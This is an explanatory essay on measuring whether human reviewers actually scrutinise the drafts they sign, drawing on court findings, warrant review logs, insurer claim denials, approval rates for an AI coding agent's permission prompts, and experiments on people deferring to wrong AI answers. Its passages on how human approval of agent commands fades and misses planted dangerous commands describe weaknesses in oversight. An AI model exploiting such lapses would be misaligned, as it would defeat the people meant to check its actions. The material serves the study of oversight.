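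The judge signed before Freeney's response existed and so could not have weighed it. This doesn't prove that the judge ignored Freeney's earlier filings. The findings misspell Millin's name throughout, but the repeated misspellings are roughly as much evidence as one would be. A reader who doesn't know how Millin spelled his name will miss them all.

Several weak signs can together be stronger evidence than any one of them if they have different causes. Steiker and colleagues propose that federal courts stop deferring to copied findings when other evidence suggests that the judge never engaged with the dispute. Such evidence includes a judge repeatedly signing the prosecution's findings verbatim, a pattern that can't be detected from a single order.

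Even the best of these signs mainly show whether the signer read and checked the draft. A judge who studied the whole file, reached a decision and then signed the draft unread would leave the same typing errors as one who never opened the file. The defence that a judge decided the case before signing unread is less convincing in Harris County than it would be elsewhere, because the judge's main task there was to establish the disputed facts, and the findings were supposed to be the result of that work.

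### Errors in AI drafts

An AI draft can contain mistakes that clerks and prosecutors seldom make, and some take more work to notice than others. A reader can spot a chatbot's leftover message just by reading the page. The reader has to open the statute to catch an invented quotation from it, and look up a cited case to learn that it was invented. Only someone who knows the file can spot a false claim about a witness.

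A leftover message is better evidence than an invented case that nobody read the text. An invented case suggests only that nobody checked it, since a judge may read it attentively and find it persuasive. That judge has exercised judgment, but on false information.

The appeal judges in the Argentine robbery case used the chatbot's leftover line as a starting point, which was sensible because the line is an ambiguous sign. According to a later ruling in the same case, Poder Judicial del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, they then examined whether the trial judge had followed the province's mandatory protocol for using AI.

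A surviving error can also implicate several people. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes a Georgia case in which the plaintiffs' lawyer drafted an order citing an authority invented by AI, and the trial judge signed it. The state's Court of Appeals called this "regrettable". Both the lawyer and the judge had a chance to check the authority, so the error is evidence against both. The error doesn't show whether the judge had decided the case before asking for the order.

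The most useful errors are those that contradict the file on a point that matters to the outcome. In Judge Wingate's order, for example, the unsupported claim about cancelled programmes was more serious than the wrong list of plaintiffs because it bore on immediate harm. Someone investigating whether a reviewer exercised judgment should check the few statements on which the result depends before checking the spelling.

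### Can writing style show who decided?

When no draft is available, researchers can look for a second writer in the finished text using stylometry, the method that Russia's linguists used in the Yukos case. Stylometry often relies on function words such as "the", "with" and "which", because writers use them without much thought and need them for any subject. Unlike the use of "horse", which depends on the case, a judge's use of "with" should depend mostly on habit.

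Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Judicial Ghostwriting*, counted 63 function words in the majority opinions of US Supreme Court justices. They reasoned that a justice who relies on a changing group of clerks should have a more variable style than one who writes alone. For each word in each opinion, they calculated how often it should appear if the justice always used it at the same rate:

*expected count = the justice's total uses of the word × the opinion's share of all the words the justice published*

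They then measured how far the real counts were from the expected ones:

*V = sum of [(real count − expected count)² ÷ expected count] ÷ [63 × (number of opinions − 1)]*

The sum covers every opinion and every function word, plus one category for all other words. V would be close to 1 if chance alone explained the differences between opinions, and it rises as the style becomes less consistent. Average scores on the court rose from about 1950, when clerks began to do more substantive work.

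The scores of individual judges fit their reported habits only in part.

| Judge | Reported drafting habits | V |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Wendell Holmes | Wrote his own opinions | 1.78 |
| Frank Easterbrook (appeals court) | Writes nearly all his own | 2.42 |
| Richard Posner (appeals court) | Wrote his own | 2.60 |
| William Rehnquist | Clerks wrote nearly all first drafts | 3.01 |
| Antonin Scalia | Took part in first drafts | 3.08 |
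| John Paul Stevens | Took part in first drafts | 3.30 |
| Thurgood Marshall | Relied heavily on clerks | 3.33 |

The highest and lowest scores look right, but Rehnquist, who confirmed that his clerks wrote the first drafts, had a more consistent style than Scalia or Stevens. Rosenthal and Yoon acknowledge that the scores can't prove reliance on clerks, because some people's writing varies more than others' and some clerks are better mimics. They also describe an earlier study, which found that individual clerks were easier to recognise in Marshall's drafts than in Lewis Powell's. Several people edited each draft in Powell's chambers, which blurred the clerks' styles. A consistent style can therefore come from clerks correcting one another.

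Changes in style over time are also hard to attribute to clerks. Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2016), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court*, found that justices write more like their contemporaries than like justices from distant periods, a pattern they call a "style of the time". Specialisation causes a similar problem. According to *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026), a study of reports by analysts who advise the US Congress, each analyst covers particular subjects, so a program could identify the subject rather than the writer. The study's results nevertheless fit authorship better than subject matter.

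### The judge who revealed which opinions his clerks drafted

Researchers usually can't check their answers in studies of this kind, because chambers keep the drafting secret. Easterbrook helped Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon check theirs for *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship* (2012). He writes his own opinions but lets each clerk write the first draft of one, usually near the end of the clerk's year. After the researchers had guessed which opinions the clerks drafted, he told them the answer in confidence.

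The researchers first tested their method on an easier task. For each of 26 years, they hid one opinion by another judge of the same court among Easterbrook's and tried to find it. They ranked the opinions from most to least suspicious by combining four measures: rare words, function words, punctuation, and a statistical summary of how each opinion used the 100 most common words. The hidden opinion ranked first in eight of the 26 years. On average it ranked about a quarter of the way down the list, compared with halfway for a random ranking.

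The clerks' drafts were much harder to find. Their average rank was the 45th percentile, barely better than chance, and the result was only weakly significant. The researchers then retrained the method on the clerk-drafted opinions from half the years and tested it on the other half. The average improved to the 40th percentile, but that gain could have been luck.

When such a method flags a single opinion, it would often be wrong. The rare-words test, for example, flagged eight of the 26 opinions by other judges and 63 of the 1,630 by Easterbrook, so only eight of the 71 flagged opinions, about 11%, were by another judge. The share is low partly because so few of the opinions were by other judges, but someone looking for the occasional ghostwritten decision in a large archive would have the same difficulty.

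Bodwin and colleagues think the clerks were hard to detect because they had spent months learning Easterbrook's style and he edited their work closely. Their account suggests that careful supervision can remove the traces of a second writer. But a clerk who imitates the judge well enough to need no editing might leave no traces either. An opinion in the judge's usual style could therefore have been reviewed closely or not at all.

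Recent models are much better at telling justices apart. Avraham, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Lifting the American Supreme Court Veil*, trained an AI model on 4,069 opinions by 17 justices. According to Texas Law's *AI Unmasks Unsigned Supreme Court Opinions* (2025), it named the correct author 91% of the time on opinions whose author was known. For the unsigned opinion in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the model attributed the background section to Rehnquist and gave Anthony Kennedy a 70% chance of having written the legal analysis. But the "author" in the training data is the justice whose name is on the opinion. Since clerks draft for most justices, the model has probably learned the combined style of a justice's chambers, and it can't separate the justice's writing from the clerks'.

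Dutch clerks also leave recognisable traces in the judgments they draft. Mascini and Holvast (2023), in *Does Delegation of Drafting Duties to Law Clerks Result in Judgments*, analysed 4,642 administrative judgments published in 2020. Those co-signed by more experienced clerks were longer and less standardised, and contained slightly fewer legal references. Standardisation was more strongly associated with the clerk's experience than with the judge's. Mascini and Holvast suggest that experienced clerks may write with more confidence, though they may also get harder cases. They call the drafting process a "black box" because they couldn't see how much the judges had changed.

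All of this evidence is about who chose the words. Easterbrook's clerks drafted opinions, but by all accounts he supervised them heavily, so a perfect detector would have identified the clerks' drafts without finding any case in which he ceded his judgment.

### What editing statistics can add

Comparing a saved draft with the signed version is more informative than analysing style, because it shows what changed. The simplest measure is overlap, such as the share of paragraphs or findings left unchanged. Another is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Both are easy to calculate for AI drafts if the software keeps the original.

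Neither measures how much a change matters. Inserting "not" before "credible" is a tiny edit that can reverse a finding, while moving every paragraph produces a huge edit distance but may leave the decision's meaning unchanged. Steiker and colleagues found both small and large edits in Harris County. One judge rearranged many of the 228 findings against a prisoner named Rhoades and repeated two of them. The final version had 232 findings, all still the prosecution's. In another case, a judge signed 113 findings after someone had crossed out, in pen, a few words about the date and place of a prison-cell search in two of them. The researchers counted this as full adoption, which fairly describes the result. But the deletions are better evidence that someone read those two findings than the rearrangement is that anyone considered the Rhoades case.

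Edits should be sorted by what the reviewer had to know to make them. Anyone can replace "utilise" with "use". Correcting a date requires some attention, and adding a fact that the draft left out usually requires opening the file. Changing the result, or removing a reason it depends on, is an override. A few added facts or overrides are better evidence of judgment than a lot of rewording.

A lack of edits is ambiguous, since a good draft may need none, or the judge may have suggested edits that were never made. Mascini and Holvast quote an insider at the Court of Justice of the European Union who describes veteran assistants ignoring the edits judges suggest, while the judges trust them and don't notice. To someone comparing the first and final drafts, such a judge would seem to have been passive during the review, but the judge's failure was not checking afterwards that the edits had been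 made.

Editing statistics also become less useful once people know their edits are being counted. Steiker and colleagues expect that if Texas simply banned the wholesale adoption of findings, judges could tinker with the prosecution's text and present it as their own. AI makes this easier because it can paraphrase a text in seconds and leave very little overlap with the original.

### Why the signs fade as drafts improve

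Suppose a court signs 1,000 AI drafts without reading them. If 20% contain an obvious mistake, an outsider can find 200 suspicious decisions. If better software cuts the rate to 1%, the outsider can find only ten, even though the judges still read none of the drafts. A drop in visible errors is therefore evidence that the drafts improved, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed them.

Software already removes some of the most revealing mistakes. According to The Washington Times (2025), Wingate said his order should have gone through a citation-checking tool. heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments* adds that the software used for such reviews itself uses AI. If the tool had caught every invented case and quotation, the public would have had less reason to ask what the judge did, even if he had done no more than he did.

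Style may become less informative in the same way. Avraham told Texas Law that he worries about an "arms race" in which justices use AI to disguise their writing. A court could also disguise AI drafting without meaning to, by asking its AI system to imitate the style of each judge's previous opinions. English appeal judges look for answers to the losing side's arguments as a sign of real consideration, but an AI system can write those answers too.

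The remaining errors are likely to be ones that a reader can't detect from the text alone, such as an omitted witness, a slanted summary or a plausible reason that doesn't fit the evidence. Finding them takes someone who knows the file and has time to repeat the work. An organisation that can't do this for every decision can still plant a few known errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

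## What can review times and approval rates reveal?

Software can record when a reviewer opened a draft, how long they kept it open and what they decided. These records remain available even when drafts improve and no longer contain typing mistakes or invented cases. The largest study to use them covers American judges who approve police searches.

Police usually need a warrant to search a home or a phone, or to test a driver's blood. An officer describes the evidence in a sworn statement, the affidavit, and a judge decides whether it gives probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting the search to turn up evidence of a crime. In Utah, the officer fills in an online template, and the judge on call gets a text message or an email. If the judge approves, the warrant often reuses the officer's wording. The officer is therefore a drafter who wants approval, much like the prosecutors in Harris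 County. Nobody argues the other side, because the suspect doesn't know about the request.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 reviews of warrant applications by about 120 Utah judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Utah's system records, to the second, when the judge opens each application and when the judge decides. The researchers know of no other state that records the opening time. Without it, the time an application spent waiting in a queue would be counted as review time.

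| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

The times are in minutes and seconds. Leaving out withdrawn applications, judges approved just over 93% at first submission and 98% in the end.

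Judges took more than twice as long to deny an application as to approve one. A denial could in principle be quicker, because one missing element is enough to refuse, while an approval requires all of them. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. But a judge who denies an application also has to type a reason for the officer, which takes time. British officials who use the Home Office's immigration tool likewise have to give a reason for one choice but not the other.

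### Could the judges have read what they signed?

Dividing an affidavit's word count by a reading speed gives the shortest time in which someone could have read it. Adults read nonfiction at about 238 words a minute on average. Judges are probably faster, especially with familiar forms, so the researchers tried speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute. The top speed is generous, because people scanning a page for particular words manage about 600.

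| Text | Words | At 238 a minute | At 350 | At 650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in a typical affidavit | 465 | 1:57 | 1:20 | 0:43 |
| Whole of a typical affidavit | 979 | 4:07 | 2:48 | 1:30 |
| A longer affidavit | 1,500 | 6:18 | 4:17 | 2:18 |

About a quarter of the affidavits had roughly 1,500 words or more. At 650 words a minute, a judge needs 2 minutes 18 seconds to read 1,500 words, not counting time to think. A judge who approves an affidavit in 57 seconds could have read at most about 620 words at that speed, and more than three-quarters of the affidavits were longer than that.

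The typical approval, which took 2 minutes 50 seconds, is harder to criticise. In that time, a judge reading at 350 words a minute could finish a typical affidavit with two seconds left to decide. A judge who skipped the standard wording could read the facts at an ordinary adult's pace and have nearly a minute to consider them. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. That may well be true, but some of those judges could have read everything that mattered.

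As with the arbitrators' timesheets, too short a time can rule out a full reading, but a long one can't prove it.

### The innocent explanations that the researchers tested

Judges and lawyers who saw early results gave several reasons why a fast review might be proper. Drink-driving warrants, which let police draw blood, are nearly identical to one another, and they are urgent because the body is breaking down the alcohol. Officers investigating a group may file several affidavits with the same facts. A judge who has already turned an application down needs to check only whether the officer fixed the problem. The researchers removed each kind of case in turn and recalculated the median.

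| Approvals included | Median time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Without drink-driving warrants | 3:11 |
| Without close copies of other affidavits | 2:38 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |

Drink-driving warrants were reviewed faster, with a median of 1:58, but removing them raised the median review time by only 21 seconds. To find close copies, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, which divides the content that two texts share by all the content in both. When they dropped every affidavit that scored 0.9 or more against any other, nearly half of the total, the median review time fell because the copies tended to be longer than average.

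To account for boilerplate (standard wording that isn't specific to the case), they first subtracted the 188 words in the general template. They then used a language model to pick out only the facts, which roughly halved the length of the typical affidavit. With only the facts counted, far fewer approvals failed the reading-speed test, but many still came too quickly for the judge to have read the facts at 650 words a minute.

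The researchers also looked at 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions. Their affidavits weren't unusually short, with a median of 1,008 words. The researchers read 40 of them. Some were brief or consisted mostly of the officer's qualifications, but one contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument for entering at night without knocking, and the judge approved the warrant in 46 seconds. To read it all in that time, the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute, more than five times the highest reading speed used in the test.

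In another case, a judge took 39 seconds to approve a phone search, apparently for drug evidence. The officer had filled in the form wrongly, so the warrant identified no person and allowed police to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The affidavit had only four sentences of facts, which did name someone. The judge probably had time to read them but still missed the mistake, so passing the reading-speed test isn't evidence of a careful review.

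### Did longer affidavits get more time?

If judges were reading the affidavits, longer ones should have taken longer to review. The researchers found a correlation coefficient (*r*) of 0.069 between length and review time, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that such a weak link suggests "a perfunctory reading".

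The figure is less damning than it looks, because a few extreme values can distort this kind of correlation. If a judge opens an affidavit, takes a phone call and comes back two hours later, the data show a long review that has nothing to do with the document's length. The researchers removed only reviews of more than 60 hours, and the longest approval left in the data took 43 hours.

The study's other results point to a clearer relationship between length and review time, with judges spending longer on the kinds of application that run longer. Motor-vehicle affidavits had a median of 659 words and a median review time of 1:58. The medians were 1,149 words and 3:22 for property crimes, and 1,416 words and 3:49 for vice and morals offences. These medians imply a speed of about 335 to 370 words a minute in all three groups. After adjusting for the type of case, the judge's background, the district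 and the time of day, each extra 600 words was associated with about one more minute of review, which is close to the speed of someone scanning for particular words. The judges apparently gave longer applications more time but looked over the additional text quickly.

### What the clock can miss

In April 2026 the Utah judiciary disputed the study in a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The judiciary said it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make its corrections. The quoted statement doesn't identify a particular error. The judiciary's own data showed an average of about 12 minutes per warrant.

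The judiciary's figure of 12 minutes and the study's main figure of three can both be right, because the first is an average and the second is a median. If nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the average is 12 minutes and the median is three. The median is therefore the better measure of how long a typical review takes. The study's average was 22 minutes and 45 seconds before the researchers removed 17 extreme cases, one of which had stayed open for 126 days, and about nine minutes afterwards. Earlier Utah data were similarly skewed. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018), the average was about eight minutes, although judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three.

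A fault in the clock would be a more serious problem. Some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review. If logging back in restarted the clock, the recorded time would be too short. The researchers found no evidence of this but admit their version of the data probably wouldn't show it. Most other errors make the recorded time too long, because the clock keeps running while the judge is interrupted, edits the warrant or walks away from the screen.

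Nobody has established how long a proper review should take. Probable cause is a low standard, and judges disagree about how much certainty it requires. In a 2016 survey of 124 judges, answers averaged about 50% but varied widely. Maximo Langer, who reviewed the review-time study for Jotwell, acknowledges that there is no baseline but finds the researchers' concerns persuasive. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether a three-minute review was too short, but 46 seconds is too short to read 2,700 words.

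Working conditions explain some of the haste. Judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune that when he was on call, he set his ringtone to something like an air-raid siren so that he wouldn't sleep through a request. During their weeks on duty, these judges also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail. These conditions are a good reason not to blame the judges personally, but the recorded review time is still the most time they could have spent reading the affidavit.

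A log is better evidence of review time than a reviewer's memory. Blanch said he could usually review a warrant in five to ten minutes, and he may be right, since some judges were much slower than the median. But judges the researchers spoke to were shocked that any review could take less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate their own times.

The only comparable earlier evidence suggests that quick approval was common long before judges could approve a warrant with one click on a green thumbs-up, so the one-click system may not explain the speed in Utah. In a study published in 1985, Richard Van Duizend and others watched 84 warrant proceedings in which officers appeared before a judge in person. The median was 2 minutes and 12 seconds, slightly faster than Utah's. The sample was small, though, and a judge who can question the officer may need less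 reading time.

### Why a 98% approval rate is hard to interpret

Officers want their warrants approved, so they learn what judges accept and write their applications to match. If judges review strictly, officers stop filing weak applications, and the approval rate rises because the review is working. The same would happen with an AI system if its developers retrained it on the drafts that reviewers rejected. But careless judges would also have a high approval rate.

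The final approval rate hides much of what reviewers did. About 10% of Utah's applications failed the first time, because a judge denied them or the officer withdrew them. Officers resubmitted most of these and eventually got approval. If an officer added missing evidence after a denial, the denial worked as intended, but the case still counts among the 98% approved. The same is true if the officer changed nothing and found a more lenient judge. The approval rate for first submissions avoids this problem, but it drops from just over 93% to 89.9% if withdrawn applications are included.

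Telling these possibilities apart requires reading the applications that judges denied. Utah keeps approved applications but deletes denied ones, within either three weeks or six months (official accounts differ), so the researchers couldn't check whether the denied applications were worse. They read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found several with weak grounds. One was for DNA from two people because police had found a stolen gun under a car seat, with no explanation of what the DNA would show.

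Judges also rarely find out that they approved a warrant wrongly. Rick Schwermer, then Utah's court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune that defence lawyers can challenge a warrant once a case reaches court, but Blanch had seen two such challenges in six years. When police search a home and find nothing, there is usually no criminal case, so no defence lawyer challenges the warrant.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

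ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, reported that the American health insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, too little time for even a fast reader to review a claim. The draft decision was a refusal, so the doctor's approval left the patient with the bill.

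The average works out at 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 claims. The doctors were signing claims in batches, not glancing at each one for a second. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," as quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

One Cigna medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, according to an excerpt in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. A doctor who did nothing else for a 160-hour working month would have had less than ten seconds for each, which supports the same conclusion without relying on Cigna's timing. This calculation is useful wherever an organisation won't release its logs but does publish how many cases its staff handle.

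Two patients sued Cigna in California, alleging that it used an algorithm called PxDx instead of the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. Insurers use standard codes for diagnoses and treatments. If a refusal depends only on whether two codes match, software can check the match, and reading the patient's file may add little.

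This is a reasonable defence of automating the check, but it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature was for. Someone with medical training may have exercised judgment when choosing which codes should match. But on these figures, the doctors who signed the batches could not have considered each patient's circumstances, which might have explained a mismatch, so their review of individual claims was nominal.

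### Why did approvals of an AI agent's commands rise?

Users of Claude Code, the programming agent whose permission prompts lead to "approval fatigue", approve requests even more often than Utah's judges do at first submission. When Anthropic introduced a mode that skips most of these prompts, it reported that users approved 93% of them, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The company later reported 97%.

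Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of users may also have changed, since those who disliked the prompts could by then turn most of them off. We can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right. Anthropic responded to the high rate by making automatic screening the default, so it no longer relies on users for most approvals. The company was promoting automatic screening when it published the 97% figure, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond the approval rate.

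### Patterns that say more than a single rate

Logs are more informative when they link a reviewer's behaviour to something that should affect it, such as how difficult the draft was. The following patterns are reasons to investigate, but each can have an innocent cause.

| Pattern | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drafts take no longer than easy ones | Weighing a difficult case should take time | The reviewer knows where to find the deciding fact |
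| Good drafts are overridden as often as bad ones | The reviewer isn't responding to the draft | The measure of quality misses what the reviewer noticed |
| One reviewer is far from colleagues | The others find problems that this one doesn't | This reviewer gets different cases or has more skill |
| The reviewer never opens the sources | Nobody can check a draft against an unread file | The reviewer read them elsewhere, or the question doesn't need them |
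| Approvals speed up late in a shift | Attention may be fading | The remaining cases are routine or resemble earlier ones |

A draft's length is only a rough measure of its difficulty. A short affidavit resting on one anonymous informant can be harder to judge than ten pages of bank records. Comparing a reviewer's times on straightforward and difficult drafts of the same type is better. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a draft open while they do something else. For that reason, de Figueiredo and his colleagues doubt that a compulsory minimum time would make judges read more.

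In the 1,000-draft example, Reviewer B sent back drafts at random, so the overrides had nothing to do with quality. Detecting this requires an independent opinion on both the accepted and the rejected drafts, so an organisation that deletes its rejected drafts, as Utah does, can't detect it.

Utah's judges varied widely in how long they took and how often they approved applications. Most had a median review time between two and four minutes, but about twenty had a median of two minutes or less, and a few were close to one minute. In one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some judges approved nearly every application while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80%. If judges in a district receive similar applications, they can't all be applying the same standard.

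The judges may not receive similar applications, however. Several police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held a request back until a judge they preferred came on duty. If they did this with their weakest requests, the lenient judges saw worse applications and still approved nearly all of them, so the judges differ in strictness more than their approval rates suggest. Each judge's rate is also partly guesswork, because the records didn't identify who had denied an application, and de Figueiredo and colleagues assigned each denial to the judge who appeared to be on call.

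Judges who had once been criminal defence lawyers reviewed warrants more than two minutes faster than the others, after controlling for other differences, so fast judges weren't necessarily the most friendly to the police. Perhaps the former defence lawyers had learned where warrants usually go wrong. Judges also got faster with each year on the bench, which could come from skill or from boredom. An outlier's times can't show which is the cause, so someone has to look at the decisions as well.

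A record that a reviewer never opened a source is more informative than a record that they did, because people can open a file without reading it. If the system holds the only copy of a source and the log has no record of the reviewer opening it, the reviewer can't have checked the draft against that source. Cigna's batch denials fit this pattern, because the doctors could reject claims without opening the patients' files.

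In an Anthropic test with planted dangerous commands, testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, according to the software site Hyrax. Fading attention is a more likely cause than later commands being harder to recognise, because a program that screened the same commands blocked a steady share throughout.

An approval rate would barely register such a decline:

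*approval rate = share of correct drafts × (1 − false override rate) + share of wrong drafts × (1 − catch rate)*

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users wrongly reject 3% of the safe ones. If the share of dangerous commands they catch falls from 17% to 5%, the approval rate rises only from 96.99% to 97.00%. A dashboard that rounds to the nearest percentage point would show no change.

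## How often do human reviewers catch an AI's mistakes?

When reviewers catch a smaller share of an AI's mistakes, their approval rate barely changes, so researchers measure that share directly by giving people AI outputs already known to be right or wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

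In the first experiment, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles in a university laboratory; 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong one to the others, always with a short explanation. Participants were free to ignore its answers.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
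|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right answers, a difference of only about 13 percentage points. People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

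Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It is close to ceded judgment, but following a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people are tempted to give even without it, and those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because access to the chatbot was randomly assigned.

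Shaw and Nave later pooled three experiments with 1,372 people. When the chatbot they consulted was wrong, people followed it 73.2% of the time, replaced its answer with the right one 19.7% of the time, and replaced it with another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. So even a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer may not find the right one.

### Doctors and law students

People follow wrong advice in professional work as well as in puzzles. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

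*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

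The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If these averages cover all six cases, and the group with flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases where its advice was sound, it scored about 62% on the three flawed ones.

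The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The course didn't make these doctors immune to flawed advice. It may still have helped them, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

A Spanish experiment did include unassisted doctors, and their results show why missed errors need to be counted carefully. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the doctor never saw. Nobody planted errors, because the cases were hard enough for the assistant to make its own.

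The doctor's first choice matched the assistant's wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of consultations when the diagnosis was displayed (29 of 51) and 40.4% when it was hidden (19 of 47). The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. Some cases mislead both doctors and AI systems, so much of the apparent deference may have been shared error. The 43% of consultations in which the doctor's first choice differed from the displayed error may therefore be a poor measure of how often doctors catch an AI's mistakes.

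The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

The most encouraging results come from a legal task. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a contest. Court staff are supposed to check each request against a list of legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 100 requests that a California court had granted. Four had defects that should have prevented judgment, another four should have led to smaller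 awards, and 37 needed corrections before being granted.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes the later version of the experiment, in which 66 law students each reviewed 12 real case files after 80 minutes of training. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI system's verdict on each requirement, with quotations from the file and links to the source pages. The system's errors occurred naturally, and it was wrong about 2% to 13% of the time, depending on the requirement.

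Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, which means their overrides corrected more errors than they introduced. The researchers don't treat this advantage over the AI as statistically established.

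| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debt balance | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The other two requirements were easy, and every group scored at least 95% on them.

These students had advantages that many reviewers lack. They could compare each recommendation with a highlighted passage, and they had up to ten minutes per file, while court staff typically take about four. Few of the files had defects, so one or two cases can change the results for an individual requirement. For example, students spotted 63% of the address defects with the AI and 68% without it, a difference of a single file.

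### Can people tell a good assistant from a bad one?

A reviewer who can't check every output might still learn how far to trust the source. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), using questions about science, logic and probability with two possible answers. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each and answered again. The chatbot argued for the answer the researchers assigned, which in the first four conversations was always right, always wrong or right half the time. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much influence the chatbot had gained or lost.

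When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues treat these two chatbots as equally persuasive. Reliance generally started high and fell only after people saw evidence of mistakes.

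The researchers chose hard questions. Students in a preliminary test answered only 47% correctly, no better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to help them notice the chatbot's mistakes. Experts in a subject should find it easier to spot an assistant that is always wrong.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment also suggests that feedback matters. They paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. The rate at which they overrode right answers fell from 12.4% to 7.8%, so they had become better at telling right from wrong, not just more suspicious. Because the group received both money and feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. Jones and colleagues varied only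 the feedback, and it was decisive in their experiments.

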